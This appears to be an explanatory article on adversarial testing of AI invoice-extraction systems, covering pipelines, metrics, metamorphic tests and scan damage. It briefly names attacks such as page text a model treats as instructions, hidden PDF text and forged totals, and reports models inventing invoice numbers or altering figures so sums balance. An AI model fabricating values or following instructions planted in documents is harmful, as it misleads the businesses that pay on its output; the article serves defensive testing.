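# Adversarial testing of document extraction AI: malformed, unfamiliar and fraudulent inputs

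## What a document extraction system does and how it can fail

Document extraction software automatically converts business papers, such as invoices, receipts, bank cheques and application forms, into named values that other software can store and act on. A company that receives an invoice needs the supplier's name, the amount it owes and the account to pay. For a long time clerks typed these into an accounting program by hand, and an extraction system does this work for them. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year.

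Adversarial testing of such a system means looking for inputs that make it fail, such as damaged scans, pages with blanks, layouts absent from its training data, files built to mislead software, and forgeries. These failures matter because the extracted values lead to payments. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, counts a single wrongly approved amount or account number as a critical financial and compliance error. Sending a correct value to a person for checking only takes some time.

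### One invoice, from file to payment

Suppose a supplier sends a bill for 1,200.00 of goods, plus 20% tax of 240.00, for a gross total of 1,440.00. The page also shows the supplier's name and tax number, an invoice number, a date and, at the bottom, the supplier's bank account as an IBAN (the international format for account numbers).

The file arrives by email or upload, and ingestion software identifies what kind of file it is. A PDF may store its text as characters or only as a picture of the page, and the two can look the same on screen. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that passes machine-readable PDFs to the model as text and converts each page of a scanned PDF into an image. The gross total can therefore reach the model as the eight characters "1,440.00" or as pixels in an image, depending on how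 the supplier made the file.

If a document arrives as an image, the system can use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert it into characters for a later program to interpret. Alternatively, a vision-language model (VLM) can take the image and written instructions and produce text.

Either way, the extraction model then fits values to a schema, which lists the fields to extract, each with a type and usually a plain-language description. In *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the software vendor LlamaIndex (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), the model must return null, the marker for "no value", for any field the document leaves unanswered. The output is normally JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, so the invoice becomes a short record with entries such as a gross total of 1440.00 and tax of 240.00.

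Validation software tests that record, usually without rereading the page. It checks whether the date is valid, whether 1,200.00 and 240.00 add up to 1,440.00, and whether the IBAN passes its checksum, a calculation on its characters that exposes most typing errors. A stricter set-up also does three-way matching, which *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) describes as comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt.

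The system then approves the record or sends it to a person for review. Approval without human review is called straight-through processing, and most of the savings come from it. Some businesses cannot use it at all. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a bank workflow that extracts figures for know-your-customer checks, where regulation requires analysts to review every field before any decision. Once a person or the system has approved the example invoice, payment software sends 1,440.00 to the account in the record.

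### How the reading step changed

Early systems paired OCR with handwritten rules, such as a search pattern for dates or a fixed zone of the page where one supplier prints its total. Each new template (the recurring layout of one issuer) needed new rules. Statistical classifiers only partly reduced this dependence on known templates. Gómez and Sánchez describe earlier work on Spanish electricity bills in which the best classifier reached 91.86% precision on templates from its training set and 67.20% on new ones. LayoutLM and its successors then combined the OCR text with the position of each word on the page, while a model called Donut dropped OCR and produced structured output directly from the page image. Jin and colleagues note that both approaches needed fine-tuning for each task. A general VLM can be used without fine-tuning if the user supplies a page image and a schema.

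It is not clear how far VLMs have displaced the older designs. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave eight models either the page image or text that a free tool had extracted from it. On scanned receipts, the best result from images was 87.46% of fields correct, and the best from text was 47.00%. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), working at SAP and Stanford with SAP's own OCR engine, found mixed results. They used F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of expected values that are returned. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.8 from images alone and 74.1 from OCR text alone, while Claude 3 Opus scored 50.1 from images and 70.1 from text. The free tool probably lost a lot of text on noisy receipts, and SAP's engine probably lost less on its own kind of document. All these models date from 2024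 and 2025, so the case for images may well be stronger now. But Shen and colleagues also report that the vast majority of mature industrial systems still run OCR followed by a second model, so a tester should first find out which design is in use.

A system's design affects the kind of mistake to expect. An OCR pipeline produces a transcript, so a tester can see whether it misread the characters or put the right ones in the wrong field. A VLM often returns values with no reliable record of where on the page they came from. Because it generates text, it can also return a plausible value that appears nowhere on the page.

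### Four definitions and three bad invoices

A *silent error* is a wrong value returned in valid form with no warning. In *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), between about 95% and 100% of the outputs of Gemma-3, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL parsed as JSON, but output that parses can still contain wrong values. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports one case in which a tax amount of 2.32 came back as 4.32, and another in which a model put the net total in the gross amount field. On the example invoice, the second error would return 1,200.00 as the gross total. The model would have read every digit correctly, but the supplier would be paid 240.00 too little.

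*Fabrication* is returning a value that the document does not support. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recognition to Reasoning* that when a receipt showed no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often produced a plausible one instead of leaving the field empty. They counted 516 hallucinations (unsupported outputs) from Gemini and 248 from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model they had tuned for the task. The small model's caution led to 849 missing values. Another benchmark with the same title as LlamaIndex's, *ExtractBench* (2026), scores omissions and fabrications separately because an omission loses true information, while a fabrication can put false information into downstream software.

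*Faithfulness* is agreement between the extracted values and what the document shows. *Authenticity* is whether the document is genuine and records a real transaction, which does not depend on how accurately the system reads it.

Suppose a smudge covers part of the gross total and the model returns 1,140.00. The invoice is authentic but the value is unfaithful, and if the model gives no warning, it has made a silent error. Validation would catch this error because net plus tax equals 1,440.00, but it can miss others. Wang and colleagues saw models, Gemini in particular, change the price of a line item or invent a tax line to make the sums add up. If a model misread the total as 1,740.00 and returned a net of 1,450.00 and tax of 290.00 to match, all three numbers would be wrong but would satisfy every arithmetic rule.

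In a different case, the page has no smudge, but someone edited the file before it arrived so that it shows 6,200.00 net, 1,240.00 tax and 7,440.00 gross. The model extracts these figures exactly and the sums agree, but the buyer is about to lose 6,000.00 to a forgery. If someone logs this as an extraction error, engineers will be sent to repair a component that works.

If an invoice's tax number field is blank and the system returns a plausible number, that number is a fabrication, even if the invoice is honest. This holds even if the model returns the supplier's real tax number from its training data, because nothing on the page supports it. Anyone relying on the record would believe that the supplier had printed a tax number, and an auditor may care whether it did. The line between misreading and fabrication is not always clear. Returning a definite figure for a total too smudged for anyone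 to read is closer to filling in a blank field than to misreading a digit.

### Accident, novelty and intent

Some difficult inputs are accidental, some are unfamiliar because they come from a different population than the training data (*out-of-distribution*), and others are created by people who want a wrong result. They also affect different stages of extraction.

| Stage | Accident | Novelty | Intent |
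|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A page lost in scanning | An unsupported file format | A PDF whose stored text differs from the visible page |
| Reading | A smudge over the total | An unfamiliar alphabet | Pixel changes computed to alter the output |
| Schema output | A blank tax number | A layout with several totals | Words on the page that a model treats as instructions |
| Validation | Sums that differ by a cent through rounding | A tax rate missing from the rules | Forged amounts that add up |
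| Approval | The same invoice sent twice | A supplier with no payment history | A forgery just below the limit for a second signature |

The cause of a failure matters mostly because it affects how often the failure happens. A company can estimate from last year's post how many scans arrive smudged, and it may decide to accept one misreading in a thousand. That estimate doesn't hold when someone causes the misreading on purpose, because a person who finds the one file in a thousand that works will send it again. The security literature covers only these deliberate failures. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explicitly excludes failures such as inaccuracy that occur without an adversary.

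### What an average hides

Suppose one invoice in a hundred lacks a tax number, and the model makes one up whenever it is missing. If each invoice has eight fields, these errors lower field accuracy by an eighth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice in the overall score.

Averages over fields also overstate how well a system performs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 750 synthetic bank cheques with four fields each. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.928 but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques. It scored 0.999 on the bank's name, which had three possible answers, and 0.772 on the date.

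An average also belongs to the documents that produced it. GPT-5 mini, in the comparison by Berghaus and colleagues, got 96.31% of fields right on clean synthetic invoices and 53.92% on scanned receipts. Patel and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on their cheques, where it reached an F1 of 0.983, and then tried it on 400 cheques from another source. It fell to 0.593 and returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400. Every record in its training data bore the year 2024. Length can do similar harm: Zhang and colleagues saw Gemini 3.5 Flash drop from 87.9% on short documents to 27.9% on long ones. (LlamaIndex's own product comes first in their ranking, which calls for some caution about the ranking, less about one model's drop.)

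Benchmark builders also filter their data. Wang and colleagues checked each receipt for authenticity and legibility before including it. This suits their purpose but removes the forged and unreadable receipts that a tester would want, and they say they did no stress tests with severe degradation or attacks. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) warns that its accuracy figures do not measure how often models hallucinate, because an extra value may be invented or may be real but unlabelled. Forgery is the least well covered of these problems. Extraction benchmarks score output against what the page shows, so a system that returned the forged 7,440.00 would be marked correct.

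A benchmark runs a fixed set of documents through several systems and compares their scores. An adversarial test starts with an outcome that nobody wants, such as payment to a stranger's account, and looks for an input that produces it. When an attempt fails, the tester changes the input and tries again. The number of successes therefore depends on the tester's effort and skill, and is not an error rate for ordinary incoming documents. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's attack team, also distinguishes red teaming (probing a system as an attacker would) from safety benchmarking. It adds that an attacker can break an AI system without gradients, the calculations of how each part of an input moves the output. To attack a document extraction system, a PDF editor may be enough.

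### What the tester must settle first

Microsoft describes red teaming as probing end-to-end systems, not just individual models. Whether an invoice test counts as a failure depends on which system is being tested. If the extraction model returns 1,140.00 for a smudged total, the model has failed, but the pipeline has worked if its arithmetic rule stops the record. Extracting the forged 7,440.00 is not a model failure, and perhaps not a pipeline failure either, but the payment process fails if nobody compares the invoice with the purchase order. The same distinction applies to bank account numbers. Berghaus and colleagues found the IBAN to be the weakest field even on clean invoices, with zeros read as the letters O or U. A checksum is good at catching these misreadings, but it can't detect a forger's substitution of his own valid IBAN. Of the measures that Yashwant and colleagues list, the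 false auto-approval rate comes closest to what a finance director would want to know.

The tester also has to specify what the attacker can see and change. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A dishonest supplier certainly has one of the capabilities NIST lists, which is control over the file the system will process. Its query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results, may be limited to learning whether it was paid. But if the buyer uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, the supplier can practise on the same model for as long as it likes. An employee may also know the validation rules and the approval limit.

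NIST classifies attackers' goals as breaking a system's availability, its integrity (making it produce the wrong output) or its privacy. Invoice fraud mostly targets integrity, but a flood of dirty scans that pushes every invoice into the review queue would attack availability, and a tester who counts only wrong payments will miss it. Underpayment and late payment also do harm, though much less than sending money to a thief, and the tester has to decide in advance how much weight to give each one.

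A written threat model for the example invoice could be short. The system under test is the pipeline up to approval. The attacker is an outsider who controls the PDF and can query the same VLM, but does not know the validation rules. The harmful outcome is automatic approval of a record whose gross total or IBAN differs from the genuine invoice. Under this threat model, an attack fails if the file goes to the review queue, even if the VLM badly misread it.

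## Deciding whether an output is wrong

An extraction system returns a record for every invoice, and a wrong record looks much like a right one. A tester needs an independent way to tell them apart, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* (2021) describes the *oracle problem* as having no oracle, or having one that costs too much to use. With invoices, the problem is mostly cost, because a clerk can nearly always find the right total by reading the page, but companies buy these systems to avoid having clerks do that work.

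Testers decide whether an output is wrong by using labelled documents, generated documents whose values they know in advance, and metamorphic tests, which compare outputs before and after a controlled change to the input. All of these methods check whether the output matches the document's contents, not whether the document is genuine.

### Labelled and generated documents

A labelled document comes with the correct value for each field, usually because someone has read the page and typed the values in, which is slow. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) spent 67.9 hours labelling 35 documents for Contextual AI's ExtractBench, including 56.1 hours on seven US company filings.

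To save labour in labelling real documents for LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and provisionally accepted any value on which all the systems agreed. Two AI coding agents examined the disagreements, and a person settled any that remained in doubt. If every system makes the same mistake, that mistake can become the official answer, and the benchmark then penalises a system that reads the page correctly. The team chose systems from different model families to reduce this risk. But an input built to fool one VLM may fool several, so agreement between models is a poor way to judge correctness in adversarial tests.

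Human labels have errors too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats each label as a measurement and asks annotators to mark fields that are illegible, absent or ambiguous. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Suppose a smudge hides the gross total on the example invoice, and an annotator labels it 1,440.00 after working it out from the net and the tax. Scoring against that label will take a point from a cautious system that returns null and give one to a system that guesses well.

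With generated documents, the tester chooses the values first and then makes the page. Patel and colleagues rendered 3,748 cheque images from a table of field values. Zhang and colleagues did the same for long lists, one of which had 26,725 rows. The labels are correct only if the page shows every value in full. If a long number runs off the edge of its cell, the label holds a value that the page does not show. Zhang and colleagues checked for clipped text automatically and then ran several extraction systems over the finished documents, which exposed bugs in the rendering code. They also note that the generated pages in several other benchmarks lack the visual variety of real business documents, so a good score on such pages may not carry over to real ones.

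Arithmetic checks can catch some extraction errors without labelled data, but they can make a weak system look better than it is. Yashwant and colleagues tested two extraction methods on 102 labelled invoices. The better one got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether net plus tax equals gross. The weaker one got 63% of fields right but still passed 80% of the checks. The sample is small, and percentages of fields and of checks aren't directly comparable. Arithmetic also can't test a supplier's name or an invoice number.

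### Four metamorphic tests on one invoice

A program that computes sines illustrates metamorphic testing. The tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so if the program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong. Such a rule is called a *metamorphic relation*. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines it as a relation M among k inputs and their outputs such that, if program P is correct on the inputs x₁, …, xₖ, then M(x₁, …, xₖ, P(x₁), …, P(xₖ)) holds.

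A broken relation proves that there is an error somewhere, but an intact one is only weak evidence that the outputs are correct, because both may be wrong in the same way. These tests are also easy to create. In *Metamorphic Testing*, which describes a technique dating from 1998, Chen and Cheung (2020) observe that testers usually discard test cases that reveal no error, and propose deriving new cases from them instead. One invoice that the system reads correctly can supply dozens of new tests.

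Here are four changes a tester could make to the example invoice, which shows 1,200.00 net, 240.00 tax and 1,440.00 gross:

| Change | Expected record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the page by two degrees | No change | Gross becomes 1140.00 |
| Alter the printed gross to 1,540.00 | Gross becomes 1540.00, nothing else changes | Gross stays at 1440.00, or net rises to 1300.00 |
| Remove the supplier's tax number | Tax number becomes null, nothing else changes | The buyer's tax number appears in the field |
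| Turn the PDF into an image | No change | A letter O replaces a zero in the IBAN |

The rotation test only works if the rotated page still shows everything. If the rotation pushes the bottom line off the page, the tester has unknowingly removed the IBAN, and the system should return null for it. The method's two main difficulties, according to *Datamorphic Testing*, are finding cases that meet a relation's conditions and finding relations that catch faults. Whether a relation catches faults depends on the change made to the document. For OCR, *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) recommends changing the whole image to find errors caused by scanners and cameras, and changing the length of individual pen strokes to find misread handwritten digits.

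Altering the gross total tests whether the model reads it or calculates it. The invoice no longer adds up, but a faithful model should still return the printed 1540.00 and leave the validation software to catch the contradiction. A pipeline also passes if it sends the record to a person. The prompt can make the test harder. Jin and colleagues ask their models for the exact text as printed but also describe the gross total as net plus tax, and a model cannot follow both instructions on the altered invoice. If the total appears twice on the page, the tester has to change both copies so that there is only one right answer.

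The tester must delete the tax number from the file, because covering it with a white box may leave the characters in the PDF's stored text. The test is worth running both with and without the printed label "Tax number", since a model is probably more likely to invent a number when there is an empty space beside a label than when there is no label.

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) bases its document workflow tests on the principle that changing a file's format should not substantively change the output. A tester can apply this principle by converting the PDF to an image sharp enough for a person to read the small print, then comparing the records extracted from each. If the records differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester needs the label to know which.

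### Present, null and missing

When the tax number is missing from a document, one system may return null and another may leave the field out of its JSON. Jin and colleagues instruct their models to omit absent fields, while Zhang and colleagues ask for null. Unless the scoring program allows for this, it will report a difference in prompts as a difference in accuracy. The two papers named *ExtractBench* handle missing fields differently.

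| Page shows | System returns | LlamaIndex's ExtractBench | Contextual AI's ExtractBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | A different value | Wrong | Depends on the field's own metric |
| A value | No key | Wrong, same as null | Omission |
| No value | A value | Wrong | Hallucination |
| No value | Null or no key | Correct in both cases | Null and missing are separate states |

Zhang and colleagues treat a missing key as null. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three states, *present*, *null* and *missing*, because an explicit null is a claim that the field is empty and a missing key is not. They name the errors of omission and hallucination, but for other combinations of states they say only that each metric applies a policy. In invoice testing, distinguishing null from missing keys is useful mainly for diagnosis. A missing key may mean that the model reached its output limit partway through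 the record, which an engineer would fix differently from an overlooked tax number.

Giving credit for correct nulls is fair, but it can raise scores on sparse documents. If four of ten fields are blank, a system that returns null for everything scores 40% under LlamaIndex's rules. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for blank and filled fields.

The two papers also differ in what counts as the same value. Zhang and colleagues allow no tolerance on numbers and mark a number wrong if it is returned as text. Ferguson and colleagues use a schema that sets a metric for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, a language model can check whether names mean the same thing, and amounts can differ by 0.1% by default. On the example invoice that margin is 1.44, so a gross total of 1441.00 would pass. That may be acceptable for a figure in an annual report, but it is strange for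 a payment.

The averaging method makes a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues average the scores of whole documents, so a long form counts as much as a short receipt. Ferguson and colleagues pool all the fields. Their seven company filings, with 369 fields each, made up 84% of the field evaluations, and none of the six models they tested produced valid output for any of them. For the same runs, the pass rate was 4.6% overall, 28.0% without the filings, and 72.9% among valid outputs, though valid outputs tended to come from the easier documents.

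### Kinds of error and their cost

An *omission* is returning no value for a field when the page shows one, and a *substitution* is returning a different value from the one shown. If the page shows no value for the field, returning any value is a *fabrication*. For example, if the page shows the buyer's tax number but not the supplier's, returning the buyer's number as the supplier's is a fabrication.

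LlamaIndex's scoring gives a record with no IBAN the same score as a record with a stranger's IBAN. The missing IBAN delays the payment until a clerk looks at it, but the wrong one may send the money to the stranger.

Lonkar proposes giving each field a weight and dividing the total weight of the wrong fields by the total weight of all fields. Suppose the example invoice has eight fields, with a weight of 10 each for the gross total and the IBAN and 1 for each of the other six, making 26 in all. A wrong IBAN then gives an error of 10/26, or 0.38, and a wrong date gives 1/26, or 0.04. The weights depend on the use. Lonkar points out that a date matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Testers should fix the weights before they see the results, because otherwise they could easily choose weights that favour a preferred system.

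Even a weighted average can hide a serious error. One wrong IBAN in a thousand otherwise perfect invoices gives an average loss of only 0.0004. Lonkar therefore adds *gates*, which are separate limits on the error rate of each critical field, and a system that breaches one fails whatever its average. His critical error rate counts missing and wrong values alike, which seems too coarse for bank accounts. A tester would do better to set a stricter limit for wrong IBANs than for missing ones.

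### From fields to whole documents

A company that wants to skip human review needs every field in a record to be right. If a system gets each of ten fields right 98% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, the share of fully correct documents is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Real errors are not independent, because a bad scan tends to spoil several fields at once. The share could range from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same document, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same 2% of documents. The independent estimate is therefore close to the worst case, and a tester should count correct documents directly instead of calculating their share from field accuracy.

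In *Improving Applicability of Deep Learning based Token Classification models during Training*, Mehra, Prieß and Himstedt (2025) define *Document Integrity Precision* (DIP) as the share of processed documents in which every token (a word or part of a word) is labelled correctly. They trained a LayoutLM model to find five fields on German receipts, using a dataset of 7,456 receipts from 903 issuers. The F1 scores for the fields ranged from 0.926 to 0.995, with a mean of 0.97, but DIP was 0.796, so about one receipt in five would need correction. When the test receipts came only from issuers absent from the training data, mean F1 was about 0.8 and DIP was 0.225.

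Even the DIP figure may overstate accuracy. The model only labels tokens that OCR has already read, so if OCR turns a 4 into a 9 and the model correctly labels the result as part of the gross total, the receipt still counts as correct. Mehra and colleagues also left out labels that they could not match to the OCR text, which probably removed some of the worst OCR errors. They did not check whether DIP predicts the amount of manual correction in a working system. For some purposes DIP is too strict, because it counts an error in the issuer's name the same as one in the total. For invoices like the example, a more useful measure would be the share of documents in which every field needed for payment has the right value.

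### Measuring attacks and detectors

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. The figure can't be interpreted until the tester has defined both an attempt and a success. Suppose a tester makes ten altered versions of each of 20 invoices, and 12 of the 200 files get a wrong IBAN approved. The success rate is 6% per file. If those 12 files come from eight different invoices, the rate is 40% per invoice, which is the better figure if the attacker can try ten versions of an invoice.

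The threat model should define what counts as a successful attack. If the attacker wants money sent to his own account, a garbled IBAN that fails its checksum is an error but not a successful attack. Testers often find it useful to report both how often the output is wrong in any way and how often it is wrong in the way the attacker wanted, since the first rate can be high while the second is near zero.

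Some components return a score instead of a value, such as a forgery detector that rates each invoice from 0 to 1. The usual measure for such scores is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of forgeries caught against the share of genuine invoices flagged as the score threshold for flagging changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine invoice, with ties counting as half, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. Suppose three forgeries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four genuine invoices score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The forgery has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

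AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks forgeries above genuine invoices, so it does not depend on how rare forgeries are. A detector with a high AUROC might catch 90% of forgeries while flagging 5% of genuine invoices. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each real forgery. A finance department would need to know that ratio before using the detector.

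### How many clean results are enough

A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, close to the 1% given by the shortcut 3/n. Lonkar calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 trials without a failure to bring the bound below one in a thousand.

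Independent trials are hard to get. Three hundred invoices from 30 suppliers, ten from each, may behave more like 30 trials than 300, because a system that can read one invoice from a supplier can probably read the rest. With 30 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is 9.5%. Testing several gates also requires more trials, because five separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all five hold. One remedy is to use a 99% bound for each gate, which raises the number of clean trials needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 459 per gate.

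Even when the trials are independent, the bound applies only to invoices drawn at random from the same source as the test set. It does not limit how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker chooses which files to send. A system that fails on 0.1% of ordinary invoices could easily pass the 300-trial test, and an attacker can keep resending a file that works. The attacker may also send a kind of file that never occurs in ordinary post, which the test does not cover.

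The attacker also does not have to know the weak spot in advance. Suppose random variations of a file succeed 0.9% of the time, a rate that 300 trials without a failure would not rule out. An attacker who tries 300 variations has a 93% chance of at least one success, and one who learns from each result will usually need fewer tries. Testing with 300 attacks instead of 300 ordinary invoices does not solve the problem either, because the bound then covers only attacks produced in the same way, and a more skilled attacker will use others.

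### Controls, repeats and hidden tests

When extraction fails on an altered invoice, the tester still has to show that the alteration caused the failure. A *matched control* is the same document without the alteration, run through the same system with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes 38 documents both as clean copies and as simulated bad scans. The correct values are identical in both versions, so any difference in score measures the effect of the scan. Comparing bad scans with clean copies of other documents would mix that effect with the effects of length and layout.

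The editing process needs a control as well. To alter the printed gross, the tester opens the PDF in an editor and saves it again, which may change its fonts or stored text. If the system then misreads the IBAN, the cause may be these changes rather than the new total. The tester can check this by retyping the original 1,440.00 in the same editor, saving the file, and seeing whether the IBAN error appears again.

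VLMs can also return different answers for the same file on different runs, so the tester should run the altered invoice and its control several times each. If the gross total is wrong in two of 20 runs on the control and three of 20 on the rotated page, there is no evidence that rotation matters, but 15 wrong totals on the rotated page would be evidence that it does. Repeated runs measure how consistently the system handles one invoice, so thirty invoices with ten runs each are not 300 independent trials. Putting 300 into the formula for the upper bound would make the system look safer than the test has shown.

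Finally, developers should not see all the tests. If they adjust a prompt until it passes a particular set of invoices, the score on that set no longer predicts performance on others. Lonkar recommends keeping a sealed set for the final check and choosing all thresholds on different data. The tester should also avoid splitting one supplier's invoices between the two sets, or the sealed set will contain near copies of documents the developers have already used. Generated documents and metamorphic tests are fairly easy to keep hidden, because the tester can keep the generating program private and produce new files for each release. Once a hidden test fails, the developers will need the file to fix the problem. The tester can still use that file to check that the fault has not come back, but has to replace it with a new hidden test.

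## Damaged scans and missing information

Most bad inputs are accidents. A supplier photographs an invoice at an angle, an office scanner pulls in two sheets at once, or someone stamps over the total. This damage either removes information from the page or moves it. If a stamp hides a digit, the system has to guess the digit or return null. If a photo tilts the page, every digit remains, but an amount may no longer be level with its label.

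### What each kind of damage does

The table shows how eight common kinds of damage could affect the example invoice, and how a tester could make each one worse in steps.

| Damage | Effect on the page | Possible error | Steps for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Neighbouring strokes merge | A 6 in the IBAN becomes an 8 | Widen the blur a pixel at a time |
| Low resolution | Each character has fewer pixels | A 3 becomes an 8 | 300, 150, 100, 75, 50 dots per inch |
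| Compression | Fine detail disappears | The decimal point vanishes | JPEG quality 90, 50, 25, 10 |
| Occlusion | A stamp, fold or thumb hides text | A digit of the total is a guess | Hide half a digit, one digit, several |
| Skew | The page rotates | The tax amount lands in the gross field | 1, 3, 10, 20, 45 degrees |
| Perspective | One edge looks longer than the opposite one | Small print at the far edge is lost | Edge ratios of 1.4, 2, 4 |
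| Cropping | An edge of the page is gone | 1,440.00 becomes 440.00 | Cut 1%, 2%, 5% from each side |
| Missing pages | A whole page is gone | A subtotal passes for the total | Remove each page in turn |

Cropping and missing pages can cause wrong payments without any misreading. If the crop cuts off the first two characters of "1,440.00", what remains is a sharp, complete-looking 440.00, and a model that returns it has read the image faithfully. Similarly, a three-page invoice may print a subtotal at the foot of page two, to carry forward. If page three is missing, that subtotal is the last and largest amount in the file. The tester should check whether the pipeline notices that "page 2 of 3" is the last page it received. (Files with a broken internal structure are a separate problem, because the page itself may be intact.)

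### Severity ladders

To find out when a system starts to fail, a tester can apply one kind of damage in steps, from none at all to more than any person could read through, and keep everything else the same. At each step the tester counts correct values, nulls and wrong values separately. Here are invented results for the gross total on 100 invoices:

| Dots per inch | Totals a person can read | System A: correct / null / wrong | System B: correct / null / wrong |
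|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 99 / 0 / 1 |
| 150 | 100 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 98 / 0 / 2 |
| 100 | 96 | 85 / 14 / 1 | 93 / 1 / 6 |
| 75 | 60 | 40 / 57 / 3 | 71 / 3 / 26 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 / 95 / 3 | 30 / 5 / 65 |

System B is at least as accurate as System A at every resolution, but most companies would be better off with A because it returns fewer wrong totals. At 75 dots per inch, A returns a wrong total on three invoices and no total on 57, while B returns a wrong total on 26 and no total on three. If the tester sets a limit of 2% wrong values in advance, then as resolution falls, B first exceeds it at 100 dots per inch and A at 75.

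The column for human readers matters because the system should return null once nobody can read the total. At 75 dots per inch, B got 71 totals right but people could read only 60, so at least 11 of B's correct answers were for totals that people could not read. The human readers should start with the worst version of each invoice, because anyone who has seen the clean copy will think they can read the bad one.

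Kinds of damage that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A digit 2 mm tall is about 24 pixels high at 300 dots per inch but only 8 at 100, so a three-pixel blur covers an eighth of its height at the higher resolution and more than a third at the lower. Eight kinds of damage, each absent or at one of three levels, give 65,536 combinations, which is far too many to test. Testing only two kinds at a time reduces this to 252 combinations. A tester could also copy combinations that occur in practice, such as perspective distortion, then blur, then compression for a phone photo. The order matters, because compressing an image before tilting it gives a different result from compressing it afterward.

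The tester must also decide how to handle runs that fail completely. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) removes complete failures, such as refusals, endless repetition and empty output, before it computes reading scores. It then keeps only documents that a model handled under all four test conditions. This makes the conditions comparable, but it can hide the worst results. The share removed for Gemini-2.5-Flash was 0.1% in one language and 6.1% in another. An invoice test should report these failures beside the accuracy figure.

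### Tilted receipts

Nakada and Tanaka (2025), in *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents*, tested a full grid of rotation and perspective. A general perspective change has eight independent parameters, too many for a grid, so they looked for a simpler description. In 200 receipt photos they sorted by eye, the receipt appeared as an isosceles trapezoid in 60.5% and as a rectangle in 35.5%. They could therefore describe nearly all of the photos with two numbers, the rotation angle and the ratio *r* of the lower edge to the upper one. They kept the receipt's area and height constant, which makes the upper edge 2/(1 + *r*) times its original width, or 40% at *r* = 4.

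Nakada and Tanaka transformed each of ten flat receipts with 19 angles from −90 to 90 degrees and nine ratios from 1/4 to 4, making 1,710 images. Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 then extracted eight fields from each image. The model could still read the characters in almost all of them, and nearly all scores for the vendor's name were above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But scores for the subtotal, tax, total and line items fell sharply at angles between the horizontal and the vertical, with the worst results for line items near −20 and 70 degrees. When the researchers asked the model for a plain transcript, it scattered items, quantities and prices from the same row over several rows and put some prices with the wrong items.

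Rotation may cause these errors by bringing an amount level with the wrong label. Suppose the label "Gross total" on the example invoice is 120 mm to the left of its amount and the lines are 6 mm apart. A rotation of three degrees raises or lowers the amount by 6.3 mm relative to its label, which puts it level with a neighbouring one. An earlier study that Nakada and Tanaka describe found little loss of accuracy until the rotation reached several tens of degrees, so Gemini evidently did not rely on height alone. A wrong amount of this kind is hard to notice because it does appear on the receipt.

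The edge ratio made little difference at 0 and ±90 degrees, so Nakada and Tanaka conclude that straightening the page is enough, without correcting perspective. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the grid and did not run a straightening program, which would make its own errors. They also tested only one model, from 2024, on ten receipts. A tester would have to rerun the grid to learn whether a current model still mixes up rows.

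### Garbage and plausible guesses

When damage removes a character, classical OCR and VLMs tend to fail differently. An idealised formula shows the reason. The probability that a damaged character is *c* depends on two factors:

p(*c* | image, context) ∝ p(image | *c*) × p(*c* | context)

The reading of a damaged character can depend on how well the marks on the page fit each possible character and how well that character fits the surrounding text. Classical OCR relies mainly on the marks. If a stain covers the second 4 in "1,440.00", OCR may return "1,4§0.00", which validation software will reject because it isn't a number. A VLM generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the image and the text so far. If the stain fits all ten digits equally well, the VLM's choice among them depends on the context. With 1,200.00 and 240.00 printed just above, the context strongly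 favours a 4, because those amounts add up to 1,440.00.

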